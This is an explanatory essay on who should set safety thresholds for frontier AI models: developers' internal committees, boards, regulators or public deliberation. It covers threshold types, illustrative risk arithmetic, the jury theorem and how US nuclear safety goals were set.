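# Who should set the safety thresholds for frontier AI models: developers' internal committees or wider input

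## What a safety threshold is and who could set it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop these models. Many of the abilities they aim for can also be used to cause harm. For example, a model that helps a chemist design a medicine may help someone else design a toxin. Developers therefore set safety thresholds, which are points fixed in advance beyond which they promise to add safeguards, hold the model back, or stop training it. A developer's safety framework is the published document that lists its thresholds and what it will do on reaching them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks.

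The developer's own executives usually set these thresholds, with advice from a staff committee. That arrangement now has critics on several sides. On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom presented recommendations that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards, as Random Lengths News reported in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Twelve days later, OpenAI itself wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that "society must answer" the question of how far machine intelligence should exceed human intelligence.

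One reason to set a threshold in advance, instead of judging each model as it comes, is to give developers time to build safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, pointed out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that protections against biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks can take a long time to build. A company that waits until a finished model turns out to be dangerous will start that work late.

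The other reason to set a limit in advance is the temptation to accept a risk once the test results come in. By then, the developer has already paid for the model, and a competitor may be about to release its own. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit written down earlier makes this harder. They also note that a company that can no longer dispute the limit has more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk.

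### Four types of threshold

Thresholds differ in what they measure. The crudest type counts training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and it gives the model's provider extra duties. Anyone with the records can check this number, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But compute is a poor measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers get the same abilities from less compute, so a small but harmful model can fall below the threshold while a large, harmless one exceeds it. Both the Frontier Model Forum and Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

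A capability threshold describes something a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical model could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This definition comes from *Path to Astra*, where OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model Astra was the first to reach the level. Under *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. These rules may change, since OpenAI began rewriting the framework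 in the summer of 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A risk threshold sets a direct limit on how probable and how severe a harm may be. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier developers have mostly not set such thresholds. OpenAI defines severe harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but this definition does not include a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to the definition, and gave the company only partial credit for having a risk tolerance.

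The last type, the red line, marks a capability or behaviour that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. An example would be a rule that nobody may build a model able to copy itself onto outside computers without permission, however good the containment. Adding safeguards can let a developer pass a capability threshold, but not a red line. The idea also has support outside the companies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign whose signatories from around the world want clear and verifiable limits on universally unacceptable risks.

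Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) warn in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that neither "capability threshold" nor "red line" has a universally accepted meaning. In 2023, OpenAI used the term "risk thresholds" for what were actually capability thresholds, with no probability attached. It is therefore safest to classify a threshold by what it measures, whatever its label.

### Three decisions inside one threshold

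When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, it was applying an existing threshold to a particular model. Somebody had earlier translated a worry about catastrophic cyberattacks into a specific capability. That translation depended on a judgement, seldom written down, about how much risk is acceptable. These are three separate decisions, and the same people need not make all of them.

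Setting a safety threshold is mainly a matter of values. According to Koessler and colleagues, it involves deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Whoever sets the threshold also has to decide which harms count, over what period and in which places. They point out that a threshold for deaths within twelve months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, thinks such choices call for discussion among many parties.

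Translating requires a different kind of knowledge: who might misuse a model, what obstacles they face now, and how far the model would reduce those obstacles. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find this step weak in current practice. The usual capability threshold reflects whether harm is possible but often leaves out the outside conditions that affect how likely it is, such as the number and skill of attackers.

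Applying a threshold consists of running tests, but it still leaves room for discretion. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that these choices shape a model's safety profile as much as the measurements do.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text), until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a "concrete milestone". He did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as International Business Times noted in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

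### From a tolerated risk to a capability

Koessler and colleagues recommend a way to connect the decisions. A developer or regulator first defines a risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to a harm. For example, an AI model gives instructions, a group acquires materials and produces a weapon, and people die. The developer or regulator uses the risk model to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back under the risk threshold become the required response. The developer then relies mainly on the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions.

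This approach is indirect because nobody can yet reliably estimate the risks of frontier models. Incidents are few, the methods are immature, and the worst outcomes are rare events, which are hard to estimate statistically. Developers can test capabilities with much less uncertainty. At least until risk estimates improve, the three authors want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

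An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a society will tolerate, from one new model, an added risk of a mass-casualty attack of 1 in 10,000 a year. Fifty groups attempt such an attack each year. Without the model each group has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success, and with the model's help the chance rises to 1 in 200,000, or 5 in 1,000,000. So the model adds 4 in 1,000,000 for each group. With chances this small it is enough to multiply by the number of groups:

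50 × 4 in 1,000,000 = 200 in 1,000,000 = 2 in 10,000

That is twice the limit, so the model has crossed the threshold. If only twenty groups make the attempt, the same calculation gives 0.8 in 10,000, and the model stays below the threshold. The model and the risk people are willing to accept are the same in both cases.

| Number in the example | Value | What kind of number it is |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk that society tolerates in a year | 1 in 10,000 | Value judgement |
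| Groups that attempt an attack in a year | 50 (or 20) | Technical estimate |
| Each group's chance without the model | 1 in 1,000,000 | Technical estimate |
| Each group's chance with the model | 1 in 200,000 | Technical estimate |

No experiment could show that 1 in 10,000 is the right limit and 1 in 100,000 the wrong one. The other numbers have true values, even if nobody knows them well, and the people who estimate them have considerable power over the outcome. Lowering the estimate from fifty groups to twenty would clear the model, just as raising the limit to 3 in 10,000 would, but it would attract far less attention. The evidence is also scattered. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and what they are capable of, so a developer working alone is largely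 guessing at the second row of the table.

The same calculation can be run backwards to turn a risk limit into a capability threshold. With fifty groups and a limit of 1 in 10,000, a model may add at most 2 in 1,000,000 to each group's chance of success. That would raise the chance from 1 to 3 in 1,000,000, so the capability threshold is the level of help that triples a group's chance. With twenty groups, it is a sixfold increase. A developer can get some evidence of how much a model helps by comparing how people manage parts of the task with and without it, which is easier than estimating the yearly probability of an attack. If safeguards reliably deny the model's help to thirty of the fifty groups, the added risk drops to 0.8 in 10,000 again.

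The result in the example also depends on the baseline from which added risk is measured. Where a danger existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to count the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Suppose that a competitor's model has already raised each group's chance to 1 in 250,000. Measured from that baseline, the new model adds only 1 in 1,000,000 for each of the fifty groups, or 0.5 in 10,000 in total, and it passes. Yet each group is as dangerous as it was in the first calculation. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem, in which each developer compares itself with the others and the total risk climbs without anyone detecting it. The choice of baseline is a value judgement too, because it settles how much risk people are exposed to.

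### Who could decide

Seven candidates for setting the thresholds come up in the debate. They appear below in order of their distance from the developer, closest first. A body's decision is binding if the developer has to follow it, and advisory otherwise.

The most internal option is for the chief executive to set thresholds with a committee of the developer's own staff. OpenAI's committee is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which reviews safeguards and makes recommendations. The committee usually advises, and the chief executive makes the binding decision. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI wrote that "Leadership is the decision-maker", a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document.

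A board committee consists of directors with power to review or overrule management on safety. Its decisions can be binding, though much of its work is reviewing decisions that managers have already made. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has this role. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the committee "may" oversee the company's safety determinations, which leaves some doubt about how often it does.

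An outside expert panel almost always advises. The group behind the California recommendations is a case in point: its members included Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and regulation, and Rob Reich of Stanford University. They could propose that the state give itself the power to order a dangerous model shut down, but they could not order anything themselves. (An external evaluator, who tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims from outside, has a different job. Evaluators mostly help to apply thresholds that somebody else has set.)

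An industry standards body writes common rules for several developers. The rules bind its members only as far as the members or a law allow, and are otherwise guidance. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan such a body, based on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

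A regulator's decisions are binding within its legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena observes that the Office often has to judge compliance by definitions that the developers wrote. In the United States, the federal government has so far preferred voluntary safeguards, while several states have passed binding laws, as Tam explains in *United States*, a summary for businesses.

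In a public consultation, anyone can comment on a proposal, and the comments are advisory. Respondents choose themselves, so they may not be representative of the population. Organisers of a deliberative assembly try to correct for this by selecting ordinary people who together resemble the population. The members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. These are usually advisory too, and are binding only if a government or company has agreed beforehand to follow them.

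These bodies can share the work. In the California plan, experts advise on thresholds and the state would make them binding. Koessler and colleagues suggest requiring a developer that exceeds a risk threshold to notify its board or a regulator, which could then have the right to veto the next step.

### Three tests for a decider

Legitimacy is the standing to make a decision that binds or endangers other people. It matters most for setting the acceptable level of risk, because many of the people a bad choice would harm are neither customers nor shareholders of the company making it. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", but they advise companies to start experimenting now. OpenAI has similarly said that whether to go ahead with AI systems that improve themselves without human direction must depend partly on "informed democratic choices"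 (quoted in Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*).

Competence is the knowledge, access and judgement needed to decide well. An excellent scientist who cannot examine the model lacks access, and so does a developer's safety team that must estimate the number of hostile groups without seeing intelligence reports. The competence needed also depends on the decision. For example, someone can hold an informed view on what risk of mass death is tolerable without being able to design a cybersecurity test.

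Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it. A developer that publishes its reasons is still not accountable in this sense if no regulator, court, board or electorate can act on a bad explanation. Martino Lena thinks that developers currently fall short on explanation too, because no one compels them to disclose that they are making choices when they decide what "safe" means or when to stop testing.

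## The arguments from legitimacy, competence and accountability

### Who gains and who bears the harm

A developer that releases a dangerous model collects the revenue, while most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. It gives the company a reason to accept more risk than suits everyone else.

The same worry arose earlier over Norway's petroleum regulations, which made the operators of offshore installations write their own criteria for an acceptable risk of major accidents. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) examined that rule using expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. They concluded that industry criteria would not generally serve society as a whole, and that the authorities should write them instead. Koessler and colleagues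 apply this conclusion to frontier AI, where they think regulators have better incentives than companies.

Some made-up figures show how large the gap can be. A developer expects to gain $1 billion from releasing a model. The release could also cause a disaster costing $100 billion, of which the developer would pay $5 billion in damages and lost business. Society as a whole, including the developer, gains $3 billion from the release and bears the full $100 billion. Each breaks even at the probability of disaster where the expected loss equals the gain:

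Developer: 1 ÷ 5 = 20%

Society: 3 ÷ 100 = 3%

If the chance of disaster is 10%, the developer's expected gain is $0.5 billion and society's expected loss is $7 billion. Even careful, honest managers who correctly add up the company's own gains and losses will accept almost seven times as much risk as society would.

Liability and reputation can narrow the gap. If the developer had to bear a third of the harm, it would break even at a 3% risk, as society does, because it also receives a third of the gain. Koessler and colleagues count liability and reputation among the business risks that a company will weigh in any case. But liability is weakest for the disasters that safety thresholds exist to prevent, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and victims have to show that its model caused the harm. Liability can also make a developer too cautious. If it had to pay the whole $100 billion,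 it would refuse any release with a risk above 1%, although society would still gain from a release at 2%.

Regulators also have distorted incentives. Officials get the blame for a disaster they allowed, but seldom for a medicine that nobody discovered because they blocked a model. An agency that ignored half of the benefit in the example would stop releases at a 1.5% risk instead of 3%. A government can also be too lenient. Developers offer their services worldwide, so the harm may occur anywhere. If the developer's home country received $2 billion of the gain and suffered $20 billion of the harm, its government could accept a 10% risk and still serve its own citizens faithfully. The externality argument therefore supports giving the decision to someone who answers to everyone at risk, but a national regulator answers to only some of those people.

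### Consent, participation and results

Even a developer with perfect incentives would be choosing a risk for people who never agreed to it. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* gives as one of its main considerations that industry should not significantly increase the risks of our daily lives without our consent. Taken literally, this principle would let a single objector block any power station or AI model. It would also overlook the people who lose when a useful technology is held back, who did not consent to that either. A more workable version gives everyone at risk a share in a collective decision, usually through a government they can vote out. Those who lose the vote will still have had a say, which they do not have when a company's internal committee decides.

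Public participation is only one source of legitimacy. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation by the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results for them. Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the process between the two and depends on whether it works well, is open and inclusive, and holds people to account. These terms come from debates about the European Union, but they also help to classify claims about AI. A developer that answers a demand for public participation by pointing to its safety record is offering output legitimacy instead of input legitimacy. A regulator that publishes its drafts and responds to objections has a claim to throughput legitimacy, even if few citizens took part and nobody yet knows how well its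 rules work.

A clean record is weak evidence that a company is keeping the risk of a rare disaster low. If a company's models had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would still have a 77% chance of getting through five years without one (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A company with a yearly risk of only 0.1% would have a 99.5% chance. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore give outsiders little help in telling the two companies apart.

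Some expert bodies have nonetheless won wide acceptance through their work. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 study by a committee of the US National Research Council, gives the example of the National Transportation Safety Board. The board analysed aircraft accidents mainly with experts from the organisations involved and took no formal input from the public, yet its conclusions were widely accepted. The committee warned that one or two embarrassing decisions could quickly undo this. Air accidents are also frequent enough for people to see whether safety is improving, while AI catastrophes will hopefully be too rare to show this.

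### Whether a committee judges well

The best argument for letting a developer's own staff set the thresholds is that they know the model. They can run it without safeguards, read test results that the company keeps secret, and respond within hours when something goes wrong. An outside panel that meets every few months and sees a summary will have less information and get it later.

On the other hand, much of the relevant knowledge lies outside the company. It can come from government intelligence reports, but also from people without scientific training. The National Academies point out that anyone planning a safety study of a pesticide should consult farm workers, because they know how people actually apply it and therefore how much of it workers are exposed to. Similarly, engineers at an electricity company may know better than an AI developer which attacks would cause a blackout.

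Independence matters too, because a well-informed person can still have a motive to reach the convenient answer. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies can use the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the results they want, with a "veneer of plausibility". Their remedies include bringing in more assessors, some from outside the company, and splitting up the question. To estimate how much a model raises the risk of a biological attack, for example, a company can ask different people about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen, growing it and releasing it, so that each assessor has less control over the final figure.

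A mathematical result helps to explain when a group will judge better than one person. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now known as the jury theorem. It concerns a group that votes between two answers, one of them correct. If each member is more likely than not to be right, all are equally reliable, and their errors are independent, then a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority. Suppose that nine committee members have to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and that each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are. Adding up the probabilities of five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes gives:

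17.2% + 26.7% + 26.7% + 15.6% + 4.0% ≈ 90%

Nine fairly good judges make a very good committee if their errors are independent. Independence is unlikely if they all work for the same company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated even when no member influences another. Secret ballots do not solve the problem, because people who share evidence, concepts and methods tend to make the same mistakes. A developer's staff rely on the same tests and have absorbed the same company culture. They may all own shares whose value depends on the release.

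If the company's tests miss something important in a quarter of cases, each member might have only a 10% chance of being right in those cases and a 90% chance in the others. On average, each member is still right 70% of the time (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%). But the committee of nine now reaches the correct answer only about 75% of the time, and adding members cannot raise its accuracy above 75%, because nearly all of them are wrong together when the tests miss something.

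The same nine people could instead be split into three groups of three, each working for a different organisation and using its own tests. Each group's tests fail just as often, but independently of the other groups' tests. If each group votes and the majority of groups decides, the chance of a correct answer rises to about 83%.

| Who decides | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| One person | 70% |
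| Nine people with independent errors | 90% |
| Nine people who rely on the same tests | 75% |
| Three groups of three, each with its own tests | 83% |

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real correlation inside a developer's committee. Still, the calculation suggests that a developer would gain more from involving a second organisation with different methods than from adding members to its own committee. Discussion inside the committee will not make up the difference because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people who already share the same information and outlook gain little from deliberating with each other.

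However, the theorem does not support simply adding outsiders. If nine independent members are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time. A large panel of people who do not understand a cybersecurity test could therefore do worse than one competent engineer. Forecasting records can help identify good judges, but only for questions that eventually get a clear answer.

The theorem also may not apply to many questions of value, because it assumes that one of the options is objectively correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. There is a correct answer to whether a model can break into a well-protected network, but there may be none to whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of mass death is acceptable. Some philosophers do think that moral questions have correct answers, and if they are right, the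 theorem could apply in principle. But someone would still have to show that a developer's employees answer such questions correctly more often than not, and it is hard to see what test could show that.

Even proven experts would not necessarily have the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts that some citizens may judge better than others. He rejects rule by the competent because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people excluded from power could rightly object. His argument matters more for decisions about how much danger strangers should live with than for technical tests, where others can check the work.

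### How experts and affected people can work together

If insiders know the model and outsiders have the better claim to decide how much risk to accept, some division of labour seems sensible. *Understanding Risk* proposed one, called the analytic-deliberative approach. It defined analysis as the use of rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions, and deliberation as people conferring, exchanging views and trying to persuade each other. Under this approach, experts estimate the risks, and the people affected help decide what the experts should study and how to interpret the results.

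American agencies had usually worked in a different order. Scientists completed their assessment, someone summarised it, and other people got involved only after that. The National Academies called this view of the summary "seriously deficient", partly because experts can give a careful answer to the wrong question. In 1994, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency completed a $6 million reassessment of the health risks of dioxin, which officials were likely to use when deciding where to allow waste incinerators. But such sites have many other dangerous chemicals, and the neighbours worry about more than cancer. Some may care more about why their town, which already has several toxic sites, should get another.

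Opponents of a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, learned that the definitive risk analysis would have to wait for test burns. They feared that by then so much money would have been spent on the plant that the government could not refuse it, whatever the tests found. More accurate measurements of the incinerator's emissions would not have addressed this fear, because it was about the order of the decisions. An AI developer that chooses an acceptable level of risk only after training a model creates the same problem.

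In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend that many different parties deliberate about thresholds. Their first draft dealt only with capabilities that malicious people could misuse. They then held a workshop with representatives of universities, companies, civil society and government, and received written comments. The final version also covers harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. This small example suggests that wider consultation can change which harms people consider, although the participants were not a cross-section of the public and the workshop was not the only influence, since a draft European code of practice was moving in a similar direction. Covering harms such as discrimination also makes the technical work harder because, as Koessler and colleagues note, regulators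 and companies still have to develop suitable measures for them.

For routine decisions with narrow effects, the National Research Council's committee suggested that a broad group could help design a general procedure and review it from time to time, instead of debating every decision in public. For decisions that recur but affect many people, such as permits for power plants, the committee recommended standard procedures with room for more deliberation when the stakes or the controversy are unusually high. Releases of frontier models resemble the second kind. A broad group could help choose the acceptable risk, and specialists could then apply the resulting threshold to each model. The broad group would meet again after a fixed period, or sooner if a model raised an unforeseen problem.

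One objection is that facts and values are not so easy to separate. In the earlier example, the model passed if twenty groups attempted an attack and failed if fifty did. An expert who is unsure of the number and enters fifty to be cautious has made a value judgement that blocking a safe model by mistake is better than releasing a dangerous one. The expert may have made other value judgements without noticing, for instance when deciding which kinds of attacker to study.

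Experts can make some of these choices visible by reporting the whole range from twenty to fifty, so that a body with more legitimacy can decide how cautious to be within it. Choices that nobody recognises as choices are harder to deal with. For this reason, the National Academies wanted agencies to presume that deliberation belongs at every step, not only before and after the technical work. In AI, this could mean letting outsiders question a test's design while there is still time to change it. They would not need to run the test themselves.

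### Objections to wide participation

Critics of wide participation point first to delay. Consultation takes time, and people who benefit from a late decision can keep asking for more consultation. The National Academies committee acknowledged this danger, and noted elsewhere in its study that regulatory agencies may also delay for strategic reasons. It replied that excluding people causes delay too, because they go to court or attack the analysis when their real complaint is about something it omitted. The committee based this on case studies and its members' experience, and admitted that there was little systematic knowledge about which methods work.

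Delaying a decision on a threshold is not always the cautious choice. If a group debates a threshold for two years, developers may release several models without one in the meantime. A temporary limit would reduce this risk if it stayed in force until the group finished. Urgent decisions about a particular model could remain with people who can act immediately, but setting the acceptable level of risk in advance should seldom be that urgent.

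Another objection is that the evidence may be dangerous. For example, a public hearing on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could teach the audience how to make one. But people can say what risk they would tolerate from a summary of how likely an attack is, how many people it could kill, and how sure the experts are. A few outsiders with security clearance can check the details behind the summary.

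The weak point of this solution is the summary. The National Academies describe how charts that rank risks by yearly deaths can leave different impressions depending on which risks appear at the top and bottom, even if all the figures are accurate. Similarly, a developer that writes the only summary a panel sees can influence the outcome without saying anything false, so the cleared outsiders should be able to write their own.

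Wide participation can also favour those who are well organised. An AI company can send lawyers and scientists to every meeting, while a patients' group or a small town may not be able to send anyone. The National Academies suggest paying for technical help from advisers whom the weaker groups trust. They also suggest that agencies get outside help in choosing participants. Selecting participants at random offers more protection, because no organisation can fill the meetings with its supporters, though lobbyists may still influence the experts who brief the participants.

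None of this prevents a powerful group from bypassing the process. In one American negotiation over chemicals in drinking water, the only significant party that had refused to take part later persuaded the Senate to pass amendments overriding the agreement. A large developer that disliked a panel's threshold could also try to persuade legislators to override it.

The most serious risk is that an organiser uses the public to approve a decision it has already made. The National Academies use the term "illusory deliberation" for cases where an organisation formally invites views but does not really consider them. They also warn of "false consensus", where a group rushes to a recommendation before agreeing on what the problem is. A developer could produce both by asking citizens which safeguards a dangerous model should have, without letting them ask whether anyone should build it. The developer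 could then claim public support for its policy.

Some safeguards can make this harder. Someone other than the developer should choose the participants and the experts, and the participants should be able to change the question. The organiser should also state beforehand what will happen to the recommendations. The National Academies mention the option of making the results legally binding on government agencies. Without such a commitment, even a sincere process may achieve nothing. California once ran a long and expensive project in which many citizens and experts helped to rank environmental risks, and the governor rejected its approach almost immediately.

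### Who answers for the decision

Someone has to answer for a threshold, whoever contributes to it. When an internal committee only advises, the chief executive is clearly responsible. But if the executive can overrule the committee in private, nobody outside the company will know about the warning. A modest remedy is to let the executive overrule the committee only in writing, with reasons that go to the board and a regulator. The company could publish a version without the dangerous details. The executive would keep the final say, but would have to defend the decision to people who may be able to punish a bad one.

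A veto gives the committee real power as long as its members can use it without losing their jobs. If the chief executive can dismiss them, they may be removed after their first refusal. Fixed terms would protect them, as would a rule that only the board or an outside body can remove them, and only for stated reasons. Members should still be removable, because one who blocked every model without explanation would be no more accountable than an executive who approved every model. A right of appeal would let the developer challenge a refusal and require the committee to defend its reasons.

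Reasons are of little use if nobody can check them. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. They add that a regulator may have to make its own risk estimates to check the company's. This requires competence. A regulator that cannot examine the model or pay specialists may have the legal power to reject a safety case without being able to tell a good one from a bad one.

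Adding more people to the process can make it harder to tell who is responsible. Suppose a model contributes to a disaster after passing every review. The test team says it ran the tests it was given, and the external evaluator says it had only a week. The advisory committee relied on both, the chief executive followed the committee, and the board saw no reason to intervene. All of this may be true. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it.

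One way to reduce the problem is to make a named person or body responsible for each decision: one for the acceptable level of risk, another for the capability threshold that follows from it, and another for the finding that a model is above or below that threshold. Investigators could then see whether the risk limit was too high, the threshold was wrongly derived from it, or the tests failed. A panel of citizens cannot easily take this kind of responsibility, because it disbands afterwards and nobody can vote its members out, but an elected official can adopt the panel's limit, defend it in public, and lose office over it.

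## How other fields decided how much risk to accept

Governments were deciding how much risk to accept long before frontier AI models existed. American and British regulators have set numerical levels for the acceptable risk of death from nuclear reactors and other industrial plants. The British Parliament put a limit on research with human embryos, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England has a rough limit on what it will usually pay for an extra year of healthy life. All of these thresholds were controversial, and experts, politicians and the public played different roles in setting each one.

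### Nuclear safety goals in the United States

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear reactors but did not define the term. For two decades the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), relied on cautious engineering rules without calculating how much risk remained. Nobody had a method for doing this until 1975, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

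In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Two months later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommended numerical safety goals. It published a trial set in October 1980. For each kind of risk, the committee proposed a limit that no plant should exceed and a lower level to aim for. One benchmark was coal pollution, which would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for a plant that generated 10 billion kilowatt-hours. The committee therefore proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two.

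Industry made its own proposals. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, suggested a maximum of one death per 10,000 people a year, about the risk in routine living, and a much lower target for designers.

The NRC then held two workshops in 1981, where people from industry, public interest groups and universities discussed the ethical and economic questions as well as the technical ones. It published a draft for public comment in 1982, revised it, and tested the new version for two years from 1983. During the trial, staff compared some of their past decisions with the goals but could not use the goals to license plants. Most of the decisions were consistent with the goals, though this depended on how the staff treated uncertainty. The NRC's commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, made the final decision in August 1986.

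Under the 1986 policy, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, which the commissioners expressed as two numerical goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%. The commissioners' choice of 0.1% was a judgement about people's attitudes as much as about reactors. They thought it was low enough that people living nearby would have no special reason to worry.

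The distance over which risk is averaged matters as well as the percentage. The 1982 draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a reactor instead of 10. The larger circle has 25 times the area, so if the population is evenly spread and nearly all the radiation falls within ten miles, the same reactor's average cancer risk would be almost 25 times lower under the draft.

### Turning the goal into engineering targets

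Engineers need a goal such as 0.1% of the country's accidental deaths converted into a probability before they can design a cooling system to meet it. Guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 for new types of reactor limits the risk of prompt death to 5 in 10 million a year, which implies that an average American has a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year.

That figure is still hard to use, because the number of deaths depends on the wind, on where people live and on how quickly they leave. In 1987 the advisory committee therefore proposed a hierarchy of goals, with simpler engineering targets at the bottom. Its target for serious damage to the reactor core was less than once in 10,000 years of operation. If that happened, the containment building around the reactor should fail to prevent a large release of radioactive material less than one time in ten. Together these give:

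1 in 10,000 × 1 in 10 = 1 in 100,000

The NRC later adopted a guideline of 1 in 100,000 a year for the chance of a "large early release", one that happens before people nearby can evacuate. A reactor with that chance of a release meets the limit on prompt deaths if the average person within a mile has no more than a 5% chance of dying in such a release (1 in 100,000 × 5% = 5 in 10 million).

| Event | Chance in a year |
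|---|---|
| An average American dies in an accident of any kind | 5 in 10,000 |
| Someone living within a mile dies promptly in a reactor accident (limit) | 5 in 10,000,000 |
| The reactor core suffers serious damage (target) | 1 in 10,000 |
| A large early release occurs (target) | 1 in 100,000 |

The NRC took about a decade to get this translation right. The 1986 policy had suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years of operation, but it did not define "large". Staff spent years trying to define it, and reported in 1993 that any definition they chose would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. The NRC abandoned the effort and in 1997 turned to early releases, a measure that the Electric Power Research Institute had introduced in 1995. The official level of acceptable risk stayed the same, but technical staff,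 using an idea from industry, decided what a plant had to do to meet it.

The NRC uses the goals to judge whether its rules are strict enough in general and whether to order improvements at existing plants. The goals are not legal limits for individual plants. In 1990 the commissioners said that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Koessler and colleagues draw on this precedent when they advise using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

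The goals also apply to each reactor separately, and the policy does not limit the number of reactors. A hundred reactors that each just met the target for core damage would have, on average, one core damage accident every hundred years.

The NRC's safety goals also do not cover land that people can no longer live on. NRC staff raised this in 2000, but recommended only a general statement about the environment because the effects were hard to predict. The commissioners declined to revise the policy. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, most of the advisory committee wanted to explore changing the framework, but the commissioners chose to update the cost-benefit guidance instead. The policy's text has not changed since 1986.

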